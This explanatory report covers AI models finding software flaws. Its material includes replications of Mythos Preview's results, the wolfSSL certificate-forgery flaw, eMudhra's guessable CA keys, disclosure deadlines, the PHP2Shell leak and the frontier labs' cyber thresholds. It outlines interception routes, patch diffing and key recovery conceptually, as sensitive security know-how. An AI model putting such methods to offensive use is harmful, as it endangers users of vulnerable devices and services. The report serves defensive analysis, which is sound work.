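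Fort gave the models the faulty function on its own, and for OpenBSD the prompt also included a hint about the type of mistake. He acknowledges that their scores are therefore an upper limit on how well they would do in a full search.

A critic then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had fixed the code. Fort ran six models three times each on the fixed function. Only one correctly classified it as safe every time, and three classified it as vulnerable every time. A model that flags every function will find every flaw, but in a library with 2,000 functions and one flaw, it would also produce 1,999 false alarms. Fort takes this as further evidence that the system around the model matters, since that system has to filter out the false alarms. The false alarms also make the eight correct answers on FreeBSD much less impressive than they first seem.

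In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by breaking into them) replies to the sceptics. The essay cites an experiment by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed out the right function.

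Vidoc got the opposite result with the same two models. Both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of their runs, and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time. The models and flaws were the same, so the difference probably comes from the prompts and tools. This supports Fort's view that the system matters a great deal. However, Mythos Preview found these flaws with a simple scaffold and a very general prompt, so a stronger model may depend less on prompts and tools.

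Other sceptics have tested whether small models can also find flaws without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw this way, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion. Another researcher built a harness that works with ordinary commercial models, and argues in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that the capability lies largely in the harness.

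In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, security expert Bruce Schneier cites AISLE's results, sees no reason to believe that Mythos Preview is unique, and calls for more transparency from AI companies. The penetration tester's essay notes that Schneier advises AISLE, which sells a competing product, but Anthropic also has a product to promote. AISLE has a good rule for its own claims. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts only flaws that appear in public advisories and that maintainers have credited. Readers can check this tally without trusting either company, but it doesn't cover exploits.

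None of these replications produced a working exploit. Fort's models described how they would attack FreeBSD, but he didn't give them tools or run their plans, and he accepts that building exploits may need a model like Mythos Preview. Vidoc Security's *Why Mythos doesn't change much* also treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, and claims only that public models can find flaws. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest on discovery. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test and the two academic benchmarks.

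Vidoc's test also included two certificate flaws, the closest comparisons with the forgery. One was in Botan, another cryptographic library, which could accept a lookalike certificate as one it already trusted. (Botan is probably the unnamed library in which Carlini and colleagues announced a certificate bypass on 7 April.) GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each found this flaw in all three runs, for less than $30 per file, so older models can find some serious flaws in certificate validation.

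Neither of the older models fully found the wolfSSL flaw. The best run identified a missing check in the right part of the code but got its consequences wrong, suggesting that an attacker might cause a crash. That mistake would not lead a model to try a forgery. However, each model had only three runs, and a model that succeeded half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The older models might well have found the flaw with a few dozen more attempts.

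## From an accepted forgery to the impersonation of a website

Even if the wolfSSL exploit works as Anthropic describes, an attacker who wants to impersonate a website still needs a victim whose software relies on wolfSSL, and usually a way to redirect that victim's connection to the attacker's server.

### Getting into the connection

A forged certificate doesn't bring users to the impostor's server. When a customer types their bank's address, their device looks up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and a series of networks carries the connection there. An impostor typically has to sit between the user and the real site, as Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* notes.

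An attacker can get into this position in several ways. Running a Wi-Fi hotspot in a café is cheap but reaches only the people who join it. An attacker who takes over a home router can change its DNS settings so that the bank's name leads to the wrong server. On a larger scale, an attacker can draw in other people's traffic by announcing false routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share information about which addresses they can reach. Internet providers are already in this position, and so are governments that control them.

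In April 2018, thieves used false BGP routes to take over part of Amazon's DNS service for about two hours and sent visitors of MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site, to a copy of it. They had no valid certificate, so browsers displayed a warning, but some visitors clicked through it and lost a total of about $150,000. A certificate that browsers accepted would have removed the warning, and the thieves would probably have taken much more. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued false certificates that browsers accepted, including one for Google, and somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran.

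An attacker doesn't need to intercept traffic if the flawed library runs on a server that identifies its clients by certificate. Companies use this arrangement, called mutual TLS, to let machines log in to one another. The attacker could connect to such a server directly, from anywhere, and present a forged client certificate. This may be the more worrying use of the wolfSSL flaw, though it isn't publicly known how many such servers ran a vulnerable build.

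### The fake bank website

Anthropic's example was a fake website for a bank or an email provider. Suppose an attacker runs a café's hotspot and a customer opens their bank's site. Chrome checks certificates with Google's own code and BoringSSL, Firefox with Mozilla's NSS, and Safari with Apple's library. None of these browsers uses wolfSSL, so each would find that the signature doesn't match the certificate and show a warning instead of the fake page.

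The example therefore does not apply to anyone who visits their bank with a major browser. It could apply to a banking app that bundles wolfSSL, or to the simple browser built into a television. The email provider example is somewhat more realistic, because devices such as office printers log in to mail servers automatically. A printer that accepted the forgery would send its password to the attacker.

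The flaw could also affect users of major browsers indirectly. Many offices inspect encrypted traffic with an appliance that connects to the website on the browser's behalf and checks the website's certificate. The appliance then gives the browser a new certificate from the company's own CA, which the office computers trust. If the appliance ran a vulnerable build of wolfSSL, it would accept the forgery, and the browser would receive only the appliance's valid certificate.

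Criminals who want bank passwords also have the easier option of registering an address that resembles the bank's, getting a free, genuine certificate for it and emailing people the link. This requires no forgery or interception. It doesn't work on a device that always connects to the same address, so a forgery is most useful against such devices. An attacker who impersonated a manufacturer's server could read what its devices send and give them false commands. The attacker could also install malicious software, unless the devices separately check a signature on each update.

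### Which defences stop which forgery

Most defences against false certificates are meant for CAs that make mistakes or lose control of their keys. They offer less protection when a library accepts signatures that no CA made. The table also includes a third case, in which an attacker steals a website's private key and uses its real certificate.

| Defence | Forgery that exploits a library flaw | Forgery signed with a CA's weak or stolen key | Real certificate with the website's stolen key |
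|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Stops it in software that enforces the logs | Exposes it but doesn't block it | No effect |
| Revocation | No effect | Stops it in software that checks the CA's certificate | Stops it in software that checks |
| Pinning | Stops it if the app expects the website's own key | Stops it unless the app expects that CA | No effect |
| Short lifetimes | No effect | No effect | Limits how long it works |
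| Browser block lists | Impractical | Stops it | Stops some cases |

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of issued certificates. A CA submits each new certificate to several logs, which return signed timestamps, and the major browsers reject a public certificate without them. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. An attacker with a CA's key can submit a forgery and get the timestamps, so a browser would accept it, but the forgery would then be on public record. A forgery that exploits a library flaw wouldn't get timestamps from a log with sound code, because the log checks the chain of signatures before accepting a certificate and would reject the forgery.

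The logs would therefore stop the wolfSSL forgery in any software that enforced them with sound code. However, an advisory quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* warns that many clients other than browsers don't enforce the logs. Small devices, which are wolfSSL's main market, probably don't either.

Revocation depends on the CA, which withdraws a certificate by publishing its serial number on a signed list or by answering queries about its status. If a forgery exploits a library flaw, the CA's keys are safe and it never issued the certificate, so it has nothing to revoke. If an attacker has an intermediate CA's key, revoking individual forgeries doesn't help, because the attacker can sign more and can usually sign a false revocation list as well. The CA above has to revoke the intermediate CA's own certificate. Even this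 protects only software that checks for revocation. Some software accepts a certificate if the check gets no answer, and an attacker who controls the connection can block the answer.

With pinning, an app contains a list of the keys it expects. Chrome had such a list for Google's sites in 2011, and the DigiNotar forgery came to light when a user in Iran reported the resulting warning. A pin on the website's own key also stops a forgery that exploits a library flaw, because the forged certificate contains the attacker's key. A pin on the CA's key would not stop it, because the forgery appears to come from that CA. Neither pin would have helped against Apple's "goto fail" flaw, which let an impostor present the website's real certificate. Pinning can also lock out genuine users if the owner changes keys and forgets to update the app.

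Industry rules cut the maximum lifetime of a new website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Shorter lifetimes give a thief less time to use a website's stolen key. In *Private key leaks insights from certificate transparency*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) used certificate lifetimes to estimate the maximum number of certificates that leaked keys could expose each year if nobody revoked them. But a forger chooses the dates on a forged certificate and can make another when it expires.

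Browser makers also distribute block lists. Chrome's list works by public key, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), so one entry covers every certificate with that key, and it takes effect without an update or a restart. This is the fastest defence against a compromised CA. Against a library flaw, a browser maker would have to block the CA whose signature the attacker forged, which would cut off all of that CA's genuine customers, and the attacker could then imitate another CA.

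### eMudhra's guessable keys

In October 2026, several of these defences were used in response to a failure at the Indian CA eMudhra. Eight of its intermediate CAs had private keys that anyone could guess.

The problem arose during a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA generates its keys, on 30 April 2025. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, eMudhra generated 16 keys on secure hardware and then used its own script to prepare them for hardware from another manufacturer. One line in the script cut each of the eight elliptic-curve keys down to its first byte. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* adds that the weak keys had similar labels to the proper ones, and staff picked the wrong set when they prepared the certificates. Nobody tested how strong the keys were or compared them with the originals. In May 2025 another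 CA, Sectigo, also vouched for all eight intermediates by cross-signing them.

A private key $d$ of this type should be a random number of about 116 digits. The public key $Q$ comes from adding a fixed point $G$ on an elliptic curve to itself $d$ times:

$$Q = dG$$

Nobody can feasibly work back from $Q$ to a random $d$, because there are about $4 \times 10^{115}$ possibilities. All eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one was 4. Anyone could compute $dG$ for each of the 255 candidates and see which result matched the public key in the certificate. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight in under a second on his laptop.

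Six of the intermediates could sign certificates for websites, and the other two could sign software. A bank that had never dealt with eMudhra was still exposed, because any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any website. Many keys therefore have to be sound. In 2021, Firefox recognised nearly 3,000 intermediate certificates under about 150 root CAs, according to Mozilla's *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates* (2021).

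The weak keys went unreported for almost 18 months and through two audits. There may have been an early warning in June 2025, when Sectigo alerted eMudhra to a problem with the revocation lists of six intermediates, which eMudhra had signed with the wrong key setup (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). If these were the same six, eMudhra investigated a problem with their keys within weeks of the ceremony and still missed how weak they were.

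A researcher known as Wayne reported the keys on Saturday 17 October 2026. Chrome received the report at 18:05 UTC and had a block in place 100 minutes later, according to Okdiario's *La clave secreta era el número 4* ("The secret key was the number 4"). Mozilla had its block in place just under three hours after its own notification. eMudhra revoked the certificates on 18 October, Apple blocked them on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Because Chrome blocked the keys themselves, its block also covered the copies that Sectigo had signed.

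### Software outside browsers

Many other programs had no such list. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a disclosure site run by a Mozilla cryptography engineer, explains that many clients don't use revocation information and need a software update before they stop trusting the intermediates. The site lists patches for Ubuntu, the programming language Go, a widely used Python package and others. Some of these patches require further work. The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* notes that developers also have to rebuild every Go application with the patched version.

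Apple's block didn't protect every program on a Mac. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* confirmed that curl, the download tool built into macOS, still accepted the compromised chain after the block, because it relied on its own file of trusted CAs and didn't check for revocations. Apple later removed the roots from that file in a system update. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, warned customers that a successful browser test didn't prove that a background service was safe.

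Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root CA that had signed the intermediates. This protects software that ignores revocation but uses Mozilla's list of trusted CAs, once it has the new list. The removal also meant that about 30,000 genuine customer certificates needed replacing. Because of the cross-signatures, the compromised intermediates also chained to a Sectigo root, so Jackson's temporary workarounds for most Linux systems remove both roots. The site advises ordinary users against trying these workarounds.

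Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) measured how much of the internet remained exposed. Cloudflare added two invisible requests to some of the pages that check whether a visitor is a bot. One went to a server with a certificate from a compromised intermediate and the other to an ordinary server, as a control. Okdiario reports that, across 50 million tests, up-to-date browsers were mostly safe. Android WebView, which displays web pages inside apps, still accepted the bad certificate in 30 to 40% of tests according to Cloudflare's text, though its graph shows a wider range. On large networks, more than half of the tests succeeded.

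These percentages aren't estimates for the whole internet, because the sample was heavily skewed and included bots that Cloudflare couldn't confirm, and the setup changed several times during the measurement. The sample also covered only clients that run JavaScript, so it left out most of the simple devices that are hardest to update. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* mentions routers and payment terminals as examples of such devices.

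### A weak CA key compared with a library flaw

A weak CA key endangers everyone whose software trusts that CA, whichever library checks the certificates, because the signature on the forgery is mathematically valid. The wolfSSL flaw endangers only devices with an affected build of wolfSSL, but on those devices an attacker could imitate more than one CA.

Some devices would be exposed to only one of the two problems. A sensor that uses wolfSSL and trusts only its manufacturer's private CA was not at risk from eMudhra's keys, but the library flaw could still let an attacker impersonate the manufacturer. A laptop with a major browser was at risk from eMudhra's keys, at least until the block arrived, but not from the library flaw.

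The eMudhra forgeries also took far less skill than a wolfSSL forgery, which had to get past the library's remaining checks. Recovering an eMudhra key required 255 guesses, and standard tools can then sign a certificate with it. For a few days in October, eMudhra's keys were therefore probably the greater danger to the public, even though the wolfSSL flaw had a near-maximum severity score.

The wolfSSL flaw is harder to remove from affected equipment. Google and Mozilla each protected their browser users within hours, without the users doing anything. No company can do that for wolfSSL, because every manufacturer has to build the corrected library into its own software and install the update on its devices. But the wolfSSL patch doesn't invalidate any genuine certificates, while distrusting a CA forces its customers to find another. eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would leave the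 website certificate business.

### Whether anyone used the keys

No misuse of the eMudhra keys has been confirmed. Google found no website certificates from the six intermediates in the public logs before it blocked them, according to The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security*. This is good evidence that nobody had used the keys against browsers that enforce the logs, since those browsers would have rejected a forgery without log timestamps. It is very weak evidence about everything else, because a forgery used against an app or a router doesn't need a log entry, and the keys were exposed for almost 18 months.

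After the disclosure, people used the keys to make certificates. In the week from 21 October, Cloudflare counted about 22,000 attempts to connect to servers that presented certificates from the compromised intermediates. Two-thirds were visits to sites set up to test for the problem. Nearly all the rest involved servers with certificates of their own. eMudhra says it never issued customer certificates from these intermediates, so outsiders had presumably made these with the recovered keys. About 160 of the connections named domains belonging to other organisations, as an impersonation would. Cloudflare saw no signs of targeted interception and thinks those servers were simply configured that way, but it doesn't rule out interception. Every connection that checked the certificate failed.

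AI's role in the discovery is just as uncertain. eMudhra says the researcher "possibly" used AI-assisted techniques. Wayne said only that he had been "playing with some new toys", which shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, takes to mean an AI model. A Hindustan Times article goes further and says AI seems to have discovered the keys, but it relies mainly on eMudhra's tentative statement.

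Otto (2026) reports in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* that, according to Helme, an AI agent later repeated the key recovery from a single prompt. This is weak evidence of what models can do, because a short program can try 255 numbers. The harder part was thinking to check whether a trusted CA's key might be that small, and the answer was public by the time of Helme's test.

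## Disclosure, patching and attackers' use of published fixes

A flaw in a library stays dangerous until the corrected version reaches users' devices, so researchers and maintainers try to keep it secret until a fix is ready. AI models make this harder because they find flaws faster than people can fix them and help attackers learn about flaws from the published fixes.

### Coordinated disclosure

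Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer and publishes it only after a fix is released or a deadline passes. Ideally, the researcher also explains how to reproduce the flaw. The maintainer confirms it, judges its severity and writes a patch. Companies that distribute the software often receive the patch early, under an embargo, to prepare their own versions. At an agreed time, the maintainer releases the patch with an advisory and a CVE number, and the distributors release their versions. The researcher usually withholds the full technical details for some weeks after that while users update.

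The deadline prevents a maintainer from leaving a report unresolved indefinitely without the flaw becoming public. Anthropic describes the usual convention as disclosure 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. For example, a flaw found and reported on 1 March would become public on 30 May if nobody fixed it, or around 16 May if the maintainer released a patch on 1 April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy that year was also to contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer had not replied within 30 days, and to allow only seven days if attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

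Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the security industry has used since 1999 to mark who may see information and when. The protocol isn't legally binding, so an embargo works only as long as everyone who receives the information accepts the restriction.

### Why a fix helps attackers

Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the patched version with the old one. Fastly, which delivers and filters web traffic, says in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that attackers routinely do this within hours of a release, even when they have only the compiled program. With an open-source library such as wolfSSL, they can compare the source code. Temporary defences can also reveal a flaw. If a company starts blocking certain requests across its network, attackers can send test requests to find out which ones are now blocked.

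A logic flaw in certificate validation is probably easier to understand from its patch than most memory flaws, because the patch is mostly the missing check. An attacker still has to make a working forgery, but models can help with that kind of work. In Hacktron's test, two models adapted a PHP exploit to a particular server within hours.

### From a library fix to a router

When wolfSSL released its fix, almost nobody's router was any safer.

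The router's manufacturer first has to know that its product contains wolfSSL. It may not know if the library came in a software kit from the maker of the router's main chip, and it may then have to wait for the chip maker to update the kit. Next, it checks whether its build includes the affected combination of algorithms. If so, it can move to the new version of wolfSSL, which may change other things the router depends on, or copy the fix into the version it already uses. Then it rebuilds the firmware (the router's built-in software) for each model, tests it and publishes it. Some routers install updates automatically. On others, the owner has to log in and press a button, which many owners never do. Models that the manufacturer no longer supports get no update.

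Industrial controllers usually take even longer to patch. A controller may run a pump or a production line, so the operator has to wait for a planned shutdown and may first want to test the new firmware on a spare machine. An attacker who studied wolfSSL's patch in April could have had months to exploit the flaw in such equipment, if they could intercept its connections.

It's hard to count how many devices still run an old version of wolfSSL. An internet scan finds only machines that respond to incoming connections, so it misses a sensor that makes only outgoing ones. When a router does respond, the scan may not show which library it uses or with which options. If the manufacturer copied the fix into an older version, the version number may also make a patched device look vulnerable.

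### How many flaws maintainers have patched

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, and that 75 of them had been patched. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. It also said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. If this average covers only the 75 patched flaws, it is too low, because it leaves out the slowest cases, which were still unpatched.

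The later totals cover flaws of every severity, so the best comparison is with the May figures for all severities, which Help Net Security reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the latest number of patches.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
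| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share has doubled in about half a year, but seven out of eight reported flaws still have no known patch. Many of the reports may be recent. Garrity counted 2,096 entries in Anthropic's public ledger as disclosed to maintainers in early September, and two months later there were 5,087. Some of the added entries could be older reports that Anthropic entered late.

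Garrity's count of fixes is much lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger on 2 November, 15 more than in September. The ledger is probably out of date, since Anthropic did not update it between late May and early September. Some maintainers also fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to search for the patches using Claude. The magazine compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes patching look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

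Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox with Mythos Preview's help. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is mainly because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Every patch also creates work for the administrators who install it. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. An administrator with that many urgent updates has to postpone some, and the fix for a rarely noticed library could easily be among them.

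### Maintainers' requests to slow down

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they would have time to design patches. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Anthropic says it agrees on a workable rate with a project's maintainers before sending a large batch of reports.

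Anthropic passes on findings that nobody has checked to maintainers who prefer to receive everything at once. In October it also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that runs its models on a project's code at the maintainers' request. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the reports come with proposed fixes. These maintainers don't have to wait for human review at Anthropic, which the company calls its bottleneck, but they have to review the findings themselves.

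Checking vulnerability reports can take maintainers a lot of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Between July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. False reports about logic flaws probably take especially long to dismiss, because there is no crash to test for.

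### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical memory flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The case shows how quickly attackers react when an embargo fails, although the flaws had nothing to do with certificates.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the delay to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while fixing something else. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the team couldn't agree on any of them. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure" and blames a lack of resources and the way the team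 made decisions.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack based on the same underlying fault. OpenAI independently reported the fault the same day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another line of attack on 24 August. AI helped with the discovery, but a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

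The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. The embargo held until about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. One of the people who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The numbers contained no technical information, but people who saw them could tell that something serious was coming. That evening, PHP's developers announced the flaws and moved the release forward by a day. About half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.

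Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records the first request from a tool named after the flaws at 03:59 UTC on 21 October, eight hours after the video. At 07:41, the software security company Chainguard released corrected versions of its own products, more than six hours before the agreed time. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) ("Confusion over serious PHP flaws after a leak and an early fix") reports that the PHP Foundation sharply criticised this because attackers could study the fix while most users had no access to it. Chainguard's co-founder defended the decision and said he had consulted several researchers. The early release may have helped some attackers, but it can't have started the attacks, because scanning had begun almost four hours earlier.

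Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that on 17 October Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on a decoy server it runs to observe attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Either information about them had leaked earlier, or someone else had found them independently.

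Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Many organisations, including London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services, took their websites offline until they could install the patch. The number of attempts greatly overstates the harm, however. Fastly notes that senders claimed a defensive purpose in about a third of the traffic it stored from tools named after the flaws, and three weeks later ITPro's consultant knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Exploiting the flaws on a real server proved harder than demonstrating them. More victims may come to light, because companies often discover a breach months later.

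In the most serious known attack, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an attacker took over Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run PHP, and used them to get into a network affiliated with the US government. Owners of these firewalls can't just install PHP's own update. Like owners of routers that contain wolfSSL, they depend on the manufacturer for a fix.

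Patching went slowly on ordinary servers too. On 19 November, four weeks after the release, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cited data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched. This figure is rather uncertain, because other counts of exposed machines range from two million to a little over five million, and because some hosting companies copied the fix into old versions without changing the version number, so a scanner could mistake a patched server for an unpatched one. But many servers certainly had no easy way to update. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that nearly 73% of installations ran versions whose official support had ended. The PHP project released no fixes for those versions, though volunteers made some.

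### A criminal zero-day probably written with AI

In the PHP case, most attackers learned of the flaws from other people's mistakes. Google has also found a zero-day exploit that a criminal group probably wrote with an AI model's help. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* describes the target as a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool that used two-factor authentication. A developer had hard-coded a trust assumption that contradicted the two-factor requirement, so an attacker with a valid username and password could skip the second step. The group planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw before the attack began.

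Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code. The exploit contained explanatory comments like those in a tutorial, a severity score that the model had apparently made up, and unusually tidy formatting. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have spotted it and asked a model to write the code.

This is the closest known parallel to a forged certificate in criminal use, because the exploit used a logic flaw in an identity check. The check was a simpler target than certificate validation, though, because the attacker needed no cryptography and already had a working password.

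No AI-built attack on certificate validation appears in Help Net Security's summary of Google's findings or in the accounts of the PHP attacks. A successful forgery leaves few traces, so this is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried one.

### The dispute over deadlines

In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Anthropic will also publish the details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious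 Bugs*. It will apply the same deadline to every flaw because it thinks a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

Both argue that a reported flaw no longer stays secret for long, because if one model can find it, someone else is increasingly likely to find it too. The PHP case supports this, since three teams reported the same flaw within two weeks. Anthropic adds that models can now help write the fixes.

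The strength of this argument depends on whether a shorter deadline really produces faster patches. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each month of finding a certain flaw independently. The chance that they find it before a patch comes out is then

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

if the patch takes three months, and 10% if it takes one. A deadline that makes the maintainer finish two months sooner removes more than half of the risk. But if the maintainer can't finish in time, publication tells every attacker about the flaw while users still have no protection.

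Critics expect that to happen often. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". PHP's developers took 71 days to release a fix after Calif's report, with several people working on the flaw full time and eventually through weekends. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September. Anthropic will make exceptions and agree on a timetable with the vendor if a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to an internet standard. Some certificate flaws could qualify for either reason.

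Another way to protect users is to publish the patch promptly but withhold the technical details for longer. This gives device makers more time, but it probably offers less protection than it used to, since attackers can work out many of the details from the patch. Secrecy can also hinder defenders, because a manufacturer needs to know which configurations are affected before it can decide how urgent an update is. wolfSSL's advisory was a reasonable compromise, because it named the dangerous combination of algorithms without explaining how to make a forgery.

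Some maintainers go further and fix flaws without publishing an advisory. Few people may notice such a patch among hundreds of routine changes, but an attacker who has a model read every change could find it. Without a CVE number, a manufacturer that uses an older version would see no reason to update. Silent fixes are therefore a poor choice for a library like wolfSSL, whose users mostly receive it through someone else's product. But according to Hindustan Times, defenders also find it difficult to spread news of a fix without tipping off their enemies. PHP's developers faced this problem when they gave administrators 18 hours' notice. The warning let many sites shut down in time, but it also drew attackers' attention to the flaws.

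More money for maintainers would make any deadline easier to meet. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that it now wants companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security work. The team had also failed to agree on a fix, which money wouldn't have solved, so it has begun to allow majority decisions.

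AI companies already contribute free scans, proposed patches and subscriptions. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, is wary of their role because they can sell both the means of attack and the defence. She also points out that checking their large batches of results takes a lot of unpaid work. Anthropic's free scanner is open only to critical projects whose maintainers apply, and people still have to judge the reports.

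wolfSSL had a fix for the flaw within a day, so shorter deadlines or better funding for maintainers would not have helped much. Most of the delay came afterwards, among manufacturers and device owners, and the deadlines that Anthropic and Project Zero set don't apply to them.

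## How AI companies set capability limits and control access

AI companies can decide who gets to use a model that builds exploits. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds, and its staff judge whether a model has reached one.

### The cyber thresholds

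OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches the Critical level if it can build zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, even if it does not plan to release the model.

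Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift here means help beyond what attackers could manage without generative AI. Before Google releases a model that reaches the threshold, the model needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It considers the stronger protection needed against states too costly for this type of risk, partly because defenders can also automate their work.

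When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google may consider whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. This is reasonable for any single release, since an attacker would use the less protected model anyway. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the latest version of the framework an improvement, but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

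Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. The policy is limited to catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law. Anthropic says this framework sorts models into tiers of capability.

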